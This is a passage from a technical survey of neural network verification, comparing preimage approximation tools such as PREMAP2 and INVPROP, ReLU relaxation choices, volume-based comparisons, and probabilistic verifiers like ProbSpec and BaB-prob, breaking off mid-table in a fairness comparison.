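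Björklund and colleagues later tried PREMAP2 on INVPROP's own outlier-detection network. It produced an over-approximation with a ratio of 1.1 in 2.9 seconds on an ordinary processor, while INVPROP's published result was 1.14 in 12 seconds with a graphics processor. They took INVPROP's figures from the 2023 paper instead of rerunning it, so the speeds are only roughly comparable. Running without a graphics processor may not have put PREMAP2 at a disadvantage, since they found that using one slowed down their small control networks. PREMAP2 also produced a 90% under-approximation in 6.9 seconds. With both approximations, it can certify some inputs as normal and others as outliers, whereas INVPROP's over-approximation certifies only outliers.

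### Combining the two

Zhang and colleagues propose a hybrid that would combine PREMAP's choice of regions and splits with INVPROP's tightening. Kotha and colleagues had already suggested in 2023 that PREMAP might benefit from their intervals.

In principle, this could also work for under-approximations. The tool would tighten the intervals under the assumption that g_i(x) < 0 when computing the lower bound L_i. The bound would then be valid at every input that violates constraint i, so L_i would be negative there, and any input with L_i(x) ≥ 0 would still satisfy the constraint. It is unclear whether the extra volume would justify tightening the intervals again after every split.

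No published experiment appears to have tested the full hybrid. PREMAP2 comes close, because after splitting a neuron it works backwards to tighten the bounds on earlier layers. But it starts from the split condition rather than the output constraint, and the gain was minor.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) offers a faster way to use output constraints. It uses linear constraints to shrink the input box, then re-evaluates each neuron's stored linear bounds over the smaller box. To find a coordinate's new upper limit, it sets the other coordinates to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy. In the parking example, one of PREMAP's first upper bounds gives the constraint −12.23x₁ − x₂ + 15.18 ≥ 0. With x₂ set to 0, x₁ can be at most 1.24. Another bound gives −0.01x₁ − x₂ + 1.18 ≥ 0, so x₂ can be at most 1.18. These two steps alone would shrink the square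 to 37% of its area and keep the whole preimage.

Zhou and colleagues report that recomputing all the bounds in one network with three hidden layers can take 10 seconds per region, compared with 0.3 seconds using their shortcut. Their full method reduced the number of regions by up to 96% on some problems. However, they use this method for worst-case verification, where the smaller box keeps the inputs that might violate the property.

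Kotha and colleagues had used output constraints for the same purpose. To prove that no violation exists, their tool, INVPROP, assumes that there is one and tightens the intervals until they contradict that assumption. On 200 handwritten-digit problems, adding INVPROP to a leading verifier raised the number proved from 149 to 154. On an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons, it proved six cases that had previously timed out.

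*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) extends INVPROP's dual formula to other activation functions and uses it to optimise bounds that cover several neurons at once. The paper's verifier solved 49% more robustness problems than the version without these bounds.

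## Does a smaller relaxation give a better worst-case bound?

Many worst-case verifiers relax a ReLU neuron by choosing the two lines that enclose the smallest area when the neuron's output is plotted against its input h. A small area means that the relaxation stays close to the true graph on average. This area describes a single neuron and does not take the output constraints into account, whereas a preimage's volume measures a set of inputs to the whole network.

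If a smaller relaxation lies inside a larger one, its worst-case bound is at least as good, because the minimum over part of a set can't be lower than the minimum over all of it. If each relaxation contains points that the other lacks, their sizes don't determine which gives the better bound.

### The smallest-area rule

The smallest convex region containing the ReLU graph on [l, u] is a triangle, bounded above by the usual upper line and below by the lines 0 and h. Its area is −lu/2. DeepPoly, the verifier in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), doesn't use the triangle because keeping two lower lines per neuron could make the number of constraints grow very rapidly as the analysis moves through the layers. It keeps only one of the two, whichever gives the smaller area.

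For a lower line with slope α, the area is

∫ from l to u of [u(h − l)/(u − l) − αh] dh = (u − l)/2 × (u − α(u + l))

The area equals u(u − l)/2 at α = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 at α = 1. It is linear in α, so no slope between 0 and 1 gives a smaller area than both ends. The rule therefore picks slope 1 when u is larger than −l and slope 0 when it is smaller. When the two are equal, every slope gives the same area, and DeepPoly uses slope 0.

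*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) had introduced a verifier called CROWN a few months earlier. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (Roth, 2021) describes CROWN's choice of slope as equivalent to DeepPoly's. An older method, Fast-Lin, gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l), which leaves an area of −lu. The smallest-area rule never leaves a larger area than this, because its area is the smaller of u and −l times their average, while Fast-Lin's is the smaller times the larger. On [−1, 2], for example, the smallest-area rule leaves an area of 1.5 and Fast-Lin leaves 2.

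The smaller areas did help in practice. Zhang, Weng and colleagues measured how far around an input a verifier can rule out adversarial examples, and CROWN's distance was up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's. They credit most of the gain to choosing the lines separately for each neuron.

### Where the rule goes wrong

The one-neuron constraint g(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5 shows how little the area says about either objective. The next table compares the two slopes on two intervals:

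| Interval | Slope α | Area between the lines | Worst-case bound | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 2] | 0 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| [−1, 2] | 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| [−2, 1] | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| [−2, 1] | 1 | 3 | −2.5 | 1 |

On both intervals, slope 0 gives the true minimum and slope 1 gives the exact preimage. The smallest-area rule picks slope 1 on [−1, 2], which is best for the preimage but worst for the minimum. On [−2, 1] it picks slope 0, which is best for the minimum but leaves the under-approximation of the preimage empty.

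The rule can also pick the worse slope for both objectives. For g(x) = ReLU(x) + 0.5 on [−1, 2], slope 0 proves the property on the whole interval. The rule still picks slope 1, because adding a constant to the output doesn't change the areas it compares. Slope 1 gives a worst-case bound of −0.5 and leaves a sixth of the interval unproved.

Two relaxations with the same area can differ in whether they prove a property. In the two-neuron example from the start, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 2.5, both neurons have inputs between −2 and 2, so the area is 4 whatever the slope of the lower bound. Slope 0 gives a worst-case bound of 0.5, which proves the property, but slope 1 gives −0.5, which doesn't.

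Dividing the area by u − l gives the average gap between the two lines, with every value of h in the interval weighted equally. The worst-case bound instead depends on the gap at one point, and the preimage approximation depends on where the output bound crosses zero. The values of h are also not equally common. If a neuron adds up ten independent inputs, each spread evenly over [−1, 1], h can range from −10 to 10 but has a standard deviation of only about 1.8, so much of the area lies over values of h that very few inputs produce.

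Several papers from 2022 argue that a smaller relaxation doesn't guarantee a better worst-case bound. *DualApp* (2022) distinguishes neuron-wise tightness, which measures each neuron's relaxation separately, from network-wise tightness, which measures the range that the verifier proves for the output. Neuron-wise tightness doesn't guarantee network-wise tightness, and *DualApp* gives this as the reason that methods based on neuron-wise tightness achieve the best results only on certain networks. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) includes a case where the relaxation with the more precise output range has the larger area.

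*Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) notes that earlier work found the tightest lines for monotonic networks, such as those with no negative weights. For ReLU networks of this kind, slope 0 is best for the minimum because every neuron reaches its lowest input at the same corner of the box, where the flat line is exact for every unstable neuron. The smallest-area rule would instead choose slope 1 wherever u is larger than −l.

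### Area as a starting point

α-CROWN avoids the problem by optimising the slopes for the output bound itself. The smallest-area rule survives mainly as a way to choose the starting slopes, and recent work extends this two-stage approach to other activation functions.

Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, start from the fact that any slope m can give a valid upper line for a function f on [l, u], as long as the line is high enough. The smallest offset that works is

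b(m) = max over x in [l, u] of (f(x) − mx)

For a lower line, the maximum becomes a minimum. Gradient descent can change the slope freely because the tool recomputes the offset each time. For functions such as tanh, a formula gives the few points where the maximum can occur. For others, before the optimisation starts, the tool encloses f between two piecewise linear functions and uses those in place of f.

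Some slopes give a valid bound that is looser than necessary. For ReLU on [−1, 2], a lower line with slope 1.2 needs an offset of −0.4 to stay below the graph. The line x is also a valid lower bound, and 1.2x − 0.4 is below it everywhere except at x = 2. Kern and colleagues therefore restrict the slopes to a range taken from the convex hull of the function's graph. For the lower line of an unstable ReLU neuron, this range is always 0 to 1, but for other functions it can be much narrower and differ from neuron to neuron.

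Their tool, SLiR, first finds the slopes that minimise the area and then optimises the output bound. On six MNIST networks with different activation functions and 100 images each, SLiR proved robustness in 333 cases with the smallest-area lines and 360 with optimised slopes, while the total running time grew from about 4,300 to 36,500 seconds. Attacks found no counterexample in 538 cases, so many of the unproved cases may be robust. Optimising the slopes raised the number of proofs from 23 to 32 on one network but left it at 76 on the network using the Swish function. On six CIFAR-10 networks, the total rose only from 103 to 108.

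The smallest-area relaxation was a good starting point for optimisation. On the five MNIST networks that α-CROWN could handle, SLiR's smallest-area lines proved 310 cases before any optimisation, compared with 135 for α-CROWN after optimisation. This gap probably arises mostly because α-CROWN breaks functions for which it has no purpose-built relaxation into simpler pieces and relaxes each piece separately. For GELU, where it does have one, SLiR proved 72 cases before optimisation and α-CROWN proved 70 after. The starting point also mattered less on two networks with sigmoid and tanh neurons. On the first, the exact version of SLiR proved 29 cases before optimisation and α-CROWN proved 27, and both proved 33 afterwards. On the second, SLiR's lead narrowed from 16 against 10 to 21 against 20.

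### Shrinking the set of neuron inputs

A relaxation also depends on the set of neuron inputs over which its lines must be valid. α-CROWN uses the box formed by the intervals [l, u]. This box can be far too large when the attacker's changes are limited by Euclidean distance, because the allowed network inputs then form a ball. In 784 dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are 28 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

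SDP-CROWN (2025) reduces this geometric loss by intersecting the box with an axis-aligned ellipsoid. But it keeps α-CROWN's slopes and adjusts only the offset, so it can have functional loss instead. Chiu and colleagues show a case where the smaller set doesn't improve the linear bound.

The same thing can happen with a single ReLU neuron. On [−1, 2], the upper line is ⅔h + ⅔. If the interval shrinks to [−1, 1] but the slope stays at ⅔, the smallest valid offset is still ⅔, because the line already touches the graph at h = −1. The smaller interval is useful only if the tool can also change the slope. A slope of ½ allows an offset of ½, and the new line is lower everywhere to the right of −1.

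Chiu and colleagues address both losses. Multiplying a ball by a weight matrix generally gives a tilted ellipsoid, so their method keeps the tilted shape instead of enclosing it in a larger one that lines up with the axes. It also lets the slopes vary freely. Finding the best bound over such a set would require solving a large semidefinite program at every step, so they replace its main constraint with a stricter condition that is much faster to check. The next table shows the share of test images that each method proved robust on five networks whose training did not limit how sharply the output can change:

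| Network | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | New method | New method with branch and bound | No attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-small NOR | 3% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| MNIST, CNN-small ADV | 0% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small NOR | 5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 0.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 0.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% | 53% |

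On networks of this kind, freeing the slopes alone improved SDP-CROWN's bounds, and adding the tilted ellipsoids improved them further. On networks trained so that their outputs change slowly with the input, the variants gave almost the same bounds, because SDP-CROWN's simpler set was already nearly exact.

### Relaxing several neurons together

Treating each neuron separately loses information about which values can occur together. Take the neurons from the two-neuron example again, but add their outputs:

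ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

With both inputs in [−1, 1], the two upper lines add up to x₁ + 2, so the proved maximum is 3. The true maximum is 2, because the two neurons can't both receive an input of 2. A joint relaxation covers both neurons' inputs and outputs at once, so it can include the constraint that the outputs add up to at most 2. It lies inside the region the separate relaxations allow, so solving the linear program over it can't give a worse bound.

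Roth tested the joint method k-ReLU on a network with nine layers of 200 neurons. Compared with DeepPoly, relaxing neurons in pairs shrank the volume of the box of possible outputs by seven orders of magnitude, and relaxing them in threes shrank it by nine. For a network with ten outputs, such as a digit classifier, the latter means each side of the box is about eight times shorter. The number of proofs rose much less. On a network of the same size, k-ReLU proved robustness in 506 cases, compared with 316 for the single-neuron verifier RefineZono.

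A joint relaxation of k neurons is a polytope in 2k dimensions, one for each neuron's input and one for its output. Computing it is slow, and a layer can have a huge number of possible groups of k neurons. *Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification* (Tang, Zheng and Liu, 2023) uses volume to choose among these groups. It extends DeepPoly's idea from areas to higher dimensions, with the expectation that groups with large polytopes add only constraints that other groups already imply.

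Their tool, FaGMR, estimates each volume without computing the polytope. If P is a simple polytope containing the neurons' possible inputs, then for ReLU neurons

1/(2k)! × Π (u_i − l_i)u_i ≤ volume ≤ vol(P) × Π u_i

where the products run over the k neurons in the group. For each neuron, FaGMR goes through the groups that contain it. It drops a group if its lower estimate is at least as large as the upper estimate of a group it has already selected. If a new group's upper estimate is no larger than the highest lower estimate among the selected groups, it replaces all of them, including some that may be smaller. A bad choice can make the relaxation looser but not invalid.

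For the groups of three neurons that Tang and colleagues use, the upper estimate is between 120 and 720 times the lower one, so FaGMR drops a group only if its bounding box is at least 120 times as large as another's. The rule also compares the sizes of the joint relaxations rather than how much each improves on relaxing the neurons separately. It therefore favours neurons with narrow intervals, where there is less relaxation error to remove.

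They compared FaGMR with Prima, the tool it builds on, which selects groups using fixed settings:

| Network | Groups, Prima | Groups, FaGMR | Seconds, Prima | Seconds, FaGMR | Proved, Prima | Proved, FaGMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 200 | 1,500 | 877 | 68.6 | 57.6 | 958 | 959 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 259 | 126 | 89.6 | 96.9 | 924 | 926 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvMed | 2,400 | 1,800 | 251.6 | 223.6 | 295 | 295 |
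| CIFAR-10, ResNet2b | 7,000 | 1,100 | 407.5 | 199.4 | 158 | 158 |

FaGMR took 11.2% less time on average and proved at least as many cases on every network. Prima ran out of memory on two of the ConvBig problems, which probably explains the difference there. So choosing groups by volume mostly helped FaGMR skip unnecessary work, and the number of proofs barely changed. The experiments don't include a version of Prima that selects the same number of groups at random, so it is unclear how much of the speedup depends on choosing by volume.

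FaGMR also proved 46.7% more cases than α,β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound verifier that combines α-CROWN and β-CROWN. But Tang and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on a CPU with a limit of 300 seconds per problem, and much of its speed comes from bounding many regions at once on a GPU.

### Volume in mathematical optimisation

Comparing relaxations by volume is an older idea than neural network verification. Lee and Morris proposed it in 1994 for combinatorial optimisation. Later work applied it to spatial branch and bound, which finds the global optimum of a nonconvex problem by relaxing and splitting it, much as a neural network verifier does.

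*Quantifying Double McCormick* (Speakman and Lee, 2015) studies the product of three variables, x₁x₂x₃, with each variable in its own interval. For a product of two variables, four linear inequalities, called the McCormick inequalities, describe the convex hull exactly. Software often handles three variables by applying these inequalities twice, first to a pair and then to the result and the remaining variable. The three choices of first pair can give different relaxations. Speakman and Lee derived exact formulas for the volumes of all three relaxations and of the convex hull, which lies inside each of them.

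For example, let x₁ and x₂ lie in [0, 1] and x₃ in [1, 3]. Multiplying x₁ and x₂ first gives the exact convex hull, with a four-dimensional volume of 7/6. Either of the other orders gives 4/3, which is 14% more. At the point (¼, ½, 1), the true product is ⅛. Multiplying x₁ and x₂ first gives an upper bound of ¼, while multiplying x₂ and x₃ first gives ½.

The justification for using volume is that it treats the optimal solution as equally likely to be anywhere in the relaxation. Speakman and Lee consider this reasonable for a measure meant to work across many different problems, but they warn that it can mislead when the objective is linear, because solutions then lie on the boundary. They wouldn't use volume to compare relaxations of a set of integer points if only linear objectives mattered. The warning also applies to worst-case verification, because the relaxed problem there is a linear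 program, which always has an optimal solution at a corner.

In *Experimental validation of volume-based comparison for double-McCormick relaxations*, Speakman, Yu and Lee (2018) tested how well volume predicts bounds. Each test problem was a weighted sum of 20 products of three variables. In the dense version, 6 variables each appeared in 10 products. In the sparse version, 20 variables each appeared in 3, and in the very sparse version, 30 variables each appeared in 2. For each version, they drew 30 random sets of intervals and 100,000 random sets of weights, then minimised and maximised the weighted sum over each of the four relaxations. The average difference between the maximum and the minimum measures how loose a relaxation is.

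The convex hull always gave the narrowest range, because it lies inside the other three relaxations. Among the three double-McCormick relaxations, the one with the smallest volume usually gave the narrowest range, and the one with the largest volume usually gave the widest. The comparison of volumes with widths used the sum of the fourth roots of the products' volumes. In the dense version, this sum predicted the average width well, and differences between the sums predicted differences in width even better. When two variables lie in [0, 1], the formulas predict that the gap between the best and worst orders is largest when the third variable's lower limit is a third of its upper limit. In a further test, the measured gap peaked close to that point for all five upper limits tried.

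There were exceptions among these three, mostly in the very sparse version, where the double-McCormick relaxation with the largest volume occasionally gave slightly better bounds than the one with the smallest. Speakman and colleagues point out that if every variable appeared in only one product, all the relaxations would give the same bounds. Each product could then move independently between its lowest and highest values, and every relaxation has those two values right. The volumes would still differ, but the extra volume would not affect the bounds on these objectives.

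In *Volume Formulae for the Convex Hull of the Graph of a Trilinear Monomial*, Makhoul and Speakman (2025) cite these experiments as strong evidence that relaxations with smaller volumes improve bounds. They extend the formula for the convex hull's volume to intervals that include negative numbers, which requires six cases. They don't yet have matching formulas for the three double-McCormick relaxations, so the relaxations can still be compared by volume only on non-negative intervals.

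The experiments average over random objectives, which suits software that must choose a relaxation before the problem is known. In robustness verification, the output constraint to be bounded is known in advance, so the verifier can optimise the slopes for it directly. PREMAP doesn't need the assumption that a solution is equally likely to be anywhere, because the volume it maximises gives equal weight to equal parts of the input region.

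## What is proved when a tool reports a covered volume?

Suppose PREMAP reports that its polytopes cover 94.5% of a preimage. Every point in those polytopes provably satisfies the property, but the 94.5% is normally an estimate, because the tool counts sampled points to estimate both the volume of the polytopes and the volume of the exact preimage.

### Statements about a proportion of inputs

The difference matters most for quantitative properties, such as "the network gives the right answer on at least 90% of this region". To check this property, Zhang and colleagues build an under-approximation and answer "true" once it fills 90% of the region. An over-approximation couldn't prove the property, because it may contain inputs that the network gets wrong.

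The soundness proof relies on the preimage containing the under-approximation. If the exact volume of the under-approximation is at least 90% of the region's volume, so is the volume of the preimage. But the algorithm compares the threshold with a volume estimated by sampling. Sampling is harmless when it only guides the search, but here a "true" answer can also depend on it.

Zhang and colleagues tested three controllers with a threshold of 90%. The under-approximation reached 90.8% for aircraft collision avoidance in 5.6 seconds, 90.0% for Cartpole in 12.1 seconds and 90.0% for Lunarlander in 429 seconds. They write that they added up the volumes of the individual polytopes, but they don't say whether they computed those volumes exactly.

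If the reported volumes are estimates, two of the three answers are uncertain. With 10,000 independent points, an estimate near 90% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so a set that fills 89.7% of the region would be estimated at 90.0% or more about one time in six. Sampling each part separately would reduce this error but not remove it. The search also checks its estimate after every round and stops the first time it reaches the target, which makes it more likely to stop on an estimate that is too high. These tasks have at most eight inputs, so computing exact polytope volumes should be feasible, and using them would make the proof apply as written.

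### How much a sample can miss

A coverage figure of 100% is the most tempting one to misread. Suppose a share u of the region lies outside the approximation. The chance that n independent points all miss it is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for u gives the 95% upper limit on the uncovered share:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of 2,000 points falls outside the set, the uncovered share could still be as high as 0.15%. With 10,000 points, the limit is 0.03%. If the uncovered share were 0.01%, all 2,000 points would miss it 82% of the time.

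Adversarial examples can occupy far less volume than these percentages. Suppose an image classifier fails only when ten particular pixels are all in the top tenth of their allowed range. Those inputs make up one ten-billionth of the region, and pushing the limit that low would take about 30 billion samples. An attacker who follows the network's gradient might find such an input in seconds.

Zhang and colleagues let every pixel of an MNIST image change by up to 0.04. The verifier α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after several minutes. PREMAP took three seconds to produce two polytopes that, the paper says, covered 100% of the region "up to sampling error". That coverage was estimated from a sample, which alone doesn't prove that the network is robust across the whole region.

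The formula also assumes that the sample was not used to build the set. In the pseudocode of Björklund and colleagues, PREMAP2 tunes the slopes on the same points it later counts, so the polytopes may fit those points better than the rest of the region. Drawing a fresh sample after the search ends would avoid both this problem and that of stopping on a lucky estimate.

### Closing the gap with worst-case bounds

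A worst-case bound can prove full coverage, which a sample cannot. At the end of a search, each piece of the region has its own linear lower bounds L₁, ..., L_K. If the minimum of every L_i over a piece is at least 0, the polytope for that piece is the whole piece. If every piece passes this test, the coverage is exactly 100%, and the tool has proved ordinary robustness without measuring any volume.

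When the pieces are boxes, the test needs only the one-line formula for the minimum of a linear function over a box. After a neuron split, the tool can enclose each piece in the box cut by one linear inequality and minimise over that larger set. In the MNIST case, two pieces and nine constraints would require 18 small linear programs. If a minimum is negative, the tool can pass that piece to a robustness verifier, which then solves a much smaller problem than the original.

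The same idea works for figures below 100% if the pieces are boxes, since the volume of a box is the product of its side lengths. Adding up the volumes of the boxes that pass gives a proved lower limit on the preimage's volume. If some constraint has a negative upper bound throughout a box, the property fails everywhere in that box, and subtracting the volumes of all such boxes from the total volume gives a proved upper limit.

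ProbSpec, the tool that rarely finished the hard traffic-sign cases, relies on this kind of accounting. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) describes an algorithm that splits the input region into boxes and bounds the network's output on each. From these bounds it computes lower and upper limits on the probability that the property holds, which tighten as the boxes shrink. The inputs may follow any distribution that lets the tool calculate the probability of a box, and a uniform distribution gives ordinary volume. The true probability is guaranteed to lie between the limits, whereas a confidence interval can miss it. The paper also proves that the algorithm eventually reaches an answer under mild conditions.

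Boxes fit a sloping boundary badly. Take the unit square and the property x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, which holds on exactly half of it. Halving both sides of every undecided box seven times gives 254 decided boxes and 128 undecided ones along the diagonal. This proves that the property holds on between 49.6% and 50.4% of the square. A single polytope describes the set exactly, even in many dimensions, where the number of boxes along the boundary grows rapidly. However, the polytope's exact volume is hard to compute in many dimensions.

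ProbSpec is fast on networks with few inputs. On a set of robustness problems for ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision avoidance networks with five inputs, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, an earlier tool that divides the input space into polytopes. It also took under a minute to solve fairness problems that FairSquare, an earlier verifier, couldn't solve in 15 minutes. Boetius and colleagues report that it compares well even with a tool by Marzari and colleagues that gives only a confidence interval.

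### Choosing the boxes with decision trees

ProbSpec's boxes come from repeated splitting. Another option is to let sampled points suggest where the boxes should go.

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues learn preimage bounds with an ensemble of randomised decision trees. Each tree cuts the input space into boxes, and the boxes whose samples satisfy the property become candidates for the approximation. The method then draws more samples to refine them. The guarantee is statistical for both the set and its coverage, so a box in the result may contain inputs that violate the property.

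By the earlier formula, if 2,000 fresh samples in one box all satisfy the property, then with 95% confidence at most 0.15% of the box violates it. For the limits on 100 boxes to hold together with 95% confidence, each box needs a confidence of 99.95%, which raises the limit to 0.38%. Such a guarantee may be good enough for describing what a network usually does, but it can't replace an under-approximation in an application where a single violating input matters.

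Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, also fit trees to samples, but they then prove what happens in each box. Their inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. If the coordinates are independent, the probability of a box is the product of one factor per coordinate:

½ × [erf((b − μ)/(√2σ)) − erf((a − μ)/(√2σ))]

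where [a, b] is the coordinate's interval, μ its mean, σ its standard deviation and erf the error function, which standard software computes very accurately. A box that extends one standard deviation either side of the mean in five coordinates has a probability of 0.683⁵, or about 15%. If the coordinates are correlated, the method first changes to coordinates that aren't.

The search repeatedly takes the undecided box with the highest probability. It draws half of its samples from the Gaussian distribution and half uniformly, to cover both the likely inputs and the edges of the box. If some samples are safe and others unsafe, it tends to discard those whose outputs are far from the boundary between the two. It then fits a regression tree to the remaining points, which splits the box with axis-aligned cuts that approximate the boundary. CROWN tries to prove each new box entirely safe or entirely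 unsafe. The search ends when the total probability of the undecided boxes is small enough.

An unlucky sample can therefore lead to badly placed cuts and a longer search, but not to a false limit. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower limit on the probability of safe behaviour, and 1 minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper limit. Li and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu and a rocket-landing controller, among other benchmarks, and report that it ran up to ten times as fast as basic branch and bound.

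### Splitting on neurons instead

Splitting the input into boxes becomes impractical for images. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) bounds the same kind of probability as ProbSpec but splits on neurons instead. It determines whether g(x) > 0 holds with at least a given probability, such as 95%.

Each part of the search has a list of conditions that specify which neurons have negative inputs and which don't. For the lower limit, the tool computes the probability that the linear lower bound on g is positive and that the linear bounds on the split neurons guarantee every condition. For the upper limit, it computes the probability that the upper bound on g is positive and that the bounds on the neurons allow every condition. The sums of these limits over all parts bracket the true probability. The tool keeps splitting the part with the largest gap between its limits until the total lower limit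 reaches 95% or the total upper limit falls below 95%.

Wang and Tsiotras prove that the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks if the probabilities are exact. With Gaussian inputs and no splits, the probability has a simple formula because it involves only one linear inequality. Each split adds another inequality, so the tool soon has to compute the probability of a polytope. In the experiments, it estimates each such probability from 100,000 samples.

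They turn these estimates into a confidence level with Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random quantities can stray from its mean. If the estimated lower limit exceeds the target by ε, the chance that the true limit misses the target is at most

exp( −Nε² / (2V + ⅔ε) )

where N is the number of samples and V adds up p(1 − p) over the parts, with p being each part's lower limit. Suppose there is one part and the target is 95%. An estimate of 95.2% leaves a chance of error of up to 1.3%. An estimate of 95.3% brings this down to about 0.005%, which meets the tool's requirement of 0.01%. If the estimate is too close to the target, the tool keeps splitting.

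More than 99.5% of the answers met this requirement. However, the experiments count an answer as a success even if time ran out before it met the requirement. The formula also uses estimates of p rather than the true values, and it applies to a single test, whereas the tool tests after every split. Over a hundred tests, each with a 0.01% chance of error, the chance of at least one error could be up to 1%.

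The next table shows the share of problems solved within two minutes. The "ordered" version splits unstable neurons in the earliest layer first. The "scored" version prioritises neurons whose split should most raise the worst-case bound on the output, but skips any neuron whose linear bounds are too likely to leave its sign undecided.

| Test set | Inputs | ProbSpec | BaB-prob, ordered | BaB-prob, scored |
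|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92.5% | 48.4% | 47.9% |
| safenlp benchmark | 30 | 41.5% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 10.0% | 93.3% | 56.7% |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 784 | 0% | 53.3% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 16 channels | 3,072 | 0% | 36.7% | 70.0% |

ProbSpec did much better on ACAS Xu and much worse everywhere else in the table. On the fully connected MNIST network, even PROVEN, an older method that never splits, solved 20%, twice ProbSpec's share. PROVEN measures the probability that one linear bound is positive, so it can count part of a region, whereas ProbSpec has to prove a whole box before it can count any of it.

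The comparison isn't entirely even, because ProbSpec's answers are proofs while BaB-prob's are statistical. Wang and Tsiotras also limited ProbSpec to four or eight boxes at a time in most of these tests, although Boetius and colleagues designed it to process many in parallel. Larger batches would probably have helped on the smaller problems, but they are unlikely to make input splitting practical with 784 inputs.

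The "scored" version chooses splits with the kind of worst-case rule that Zhang and colleagues rejected for volume. On convolutional networks it needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than the "ordered" version. A worst-case rule can therefore be useful in a search for probability, at least with a filter that accounts for the input distribution. Nobody has compared the "scored" version's rule with PREMAP2's rules.

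### Better estimates in PREMAP2

PREMAP2 still estimates volumes by sampling, but tries to make the estimates more reliable. It starts with 10,000 points by default and adds more when it splits a region that has fewer than 2,000.

PREMAP2 first uses rejection sampling, which draws points from the whole input region and keeps those in the subregion defined by the splits. After ten even splits, it keeps only about one point in a thousand, so it switches to hit-and-run sampling. Starting from a point inside a polytope, it picks a random direction, finds where the line in that direction exits the polytope at each end, and moves to a random point on the segment between them. Repeating this produces points spread evenly through the polytope. Consecutive points are close together, so the tool takes several steps before recording the next one. The polytope is only an outer bound on the subregion,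 so PREMAP2 also runs the network on each point and discards those for which a split neuron is on the wrong side of its split.

After neuron splits, a region's volume is itself an estimate. PREMAP2 multiplies the volume of C by the share of points on the region's side of each split. With 2,000 points and an even split, each share has a relative standard error of about 2.2%, so after ten splits the region's volume has one of about 7%. The errors partly cancel in the total, because an overestimate on one side of a split means an underestimate on the other.

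PREMAP2 uses the bootstrap to estimate the remaining error. It redraws each sample from its own points with replacement about a thousand times and recalculates the volumes each time. The middle 90% of the results form a 90% confidence interval. Both sides of a split must use the same redrawn samples, or their errors would no longer cancel.

For random patches on images, Björklund and colleagues found that most intervals were less than one percentage point wide with 2,000 samples. This is partly because the preimages in these tasks often fill nearly the whole region. With 2,000 independent samples, a 90% interval is about 0.7 percentage points wide around a share of 99%, but about 3.7 around 50%. The same sample size may therefore give much wider intervals on other tasks.

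They also checked that the ordinary volume estimates fell inside the bootstrap intervals at least 90% of the time. This is a weak test, since a bootstrap interval is built around the estimate. A stronger test would measure how often the interval contains the true volume, which they could have done on the parking network, where the exact preimages are known.

The bootstrap also fails when the estimated coverage is 100%. If all 2,000 points lie in the approximation, every redrawn sample contains only covered points, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The 3/n formula is the better choice here because it still allows for an uncovered share of up to 0.15%.

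### Weights and the fairness comparison

When some inputs are more likely than others, PREMAP2 can give each sampled point x a weight w(x) and replace its counts with weighted averages. For patches on a dark photograph, for example, Björklund and colleagues gave less weight to those with pixels brighter than any in the photograph. The weights change only the estimated probability of the under-approximation, not the proof that it is correct.

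Uneven weights make a sample less informative. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w(x))² / Σ w(x)²

If 100 of 10,000 points have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, the sample's effective size is only about 392 equally weighted points. The effective size was at least 30% of the actual size in the photograph example, but much smaller in a fairness experiment.

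That experiment compared PREMAP2 with ProbSpec on networks that predict whether a person has a high income. It examined whether the networks predict a high income more often for men than for women, even though they don't receive the person's sex as an input. The inputs follow a Bayesian network, a probability model in which some variables depend on others. Boetius and colleagues had used input ranges so wide that hardly any uniform samples represented likely people, so Björklund and colleagues narrowed the ranges for both tools.

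The smaller network has three inputs and two hidden neurons. The larger one has five inputs and two hidden layers, of ten and five neurons. The table gives the limits on the probability of a high-income prediction, with the variation between random seeds for PREMAP2:

| Network | Group | PREMAP2, lower | PREMAP2, upper | ProbSpec, lower | ProbSpec, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Women | 0.584 ± 0.026 | same | 0.564 | 0.574 |
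| Smaller | Men | 0.695 ± 0.015 | same | 0.678 | 0.688 |
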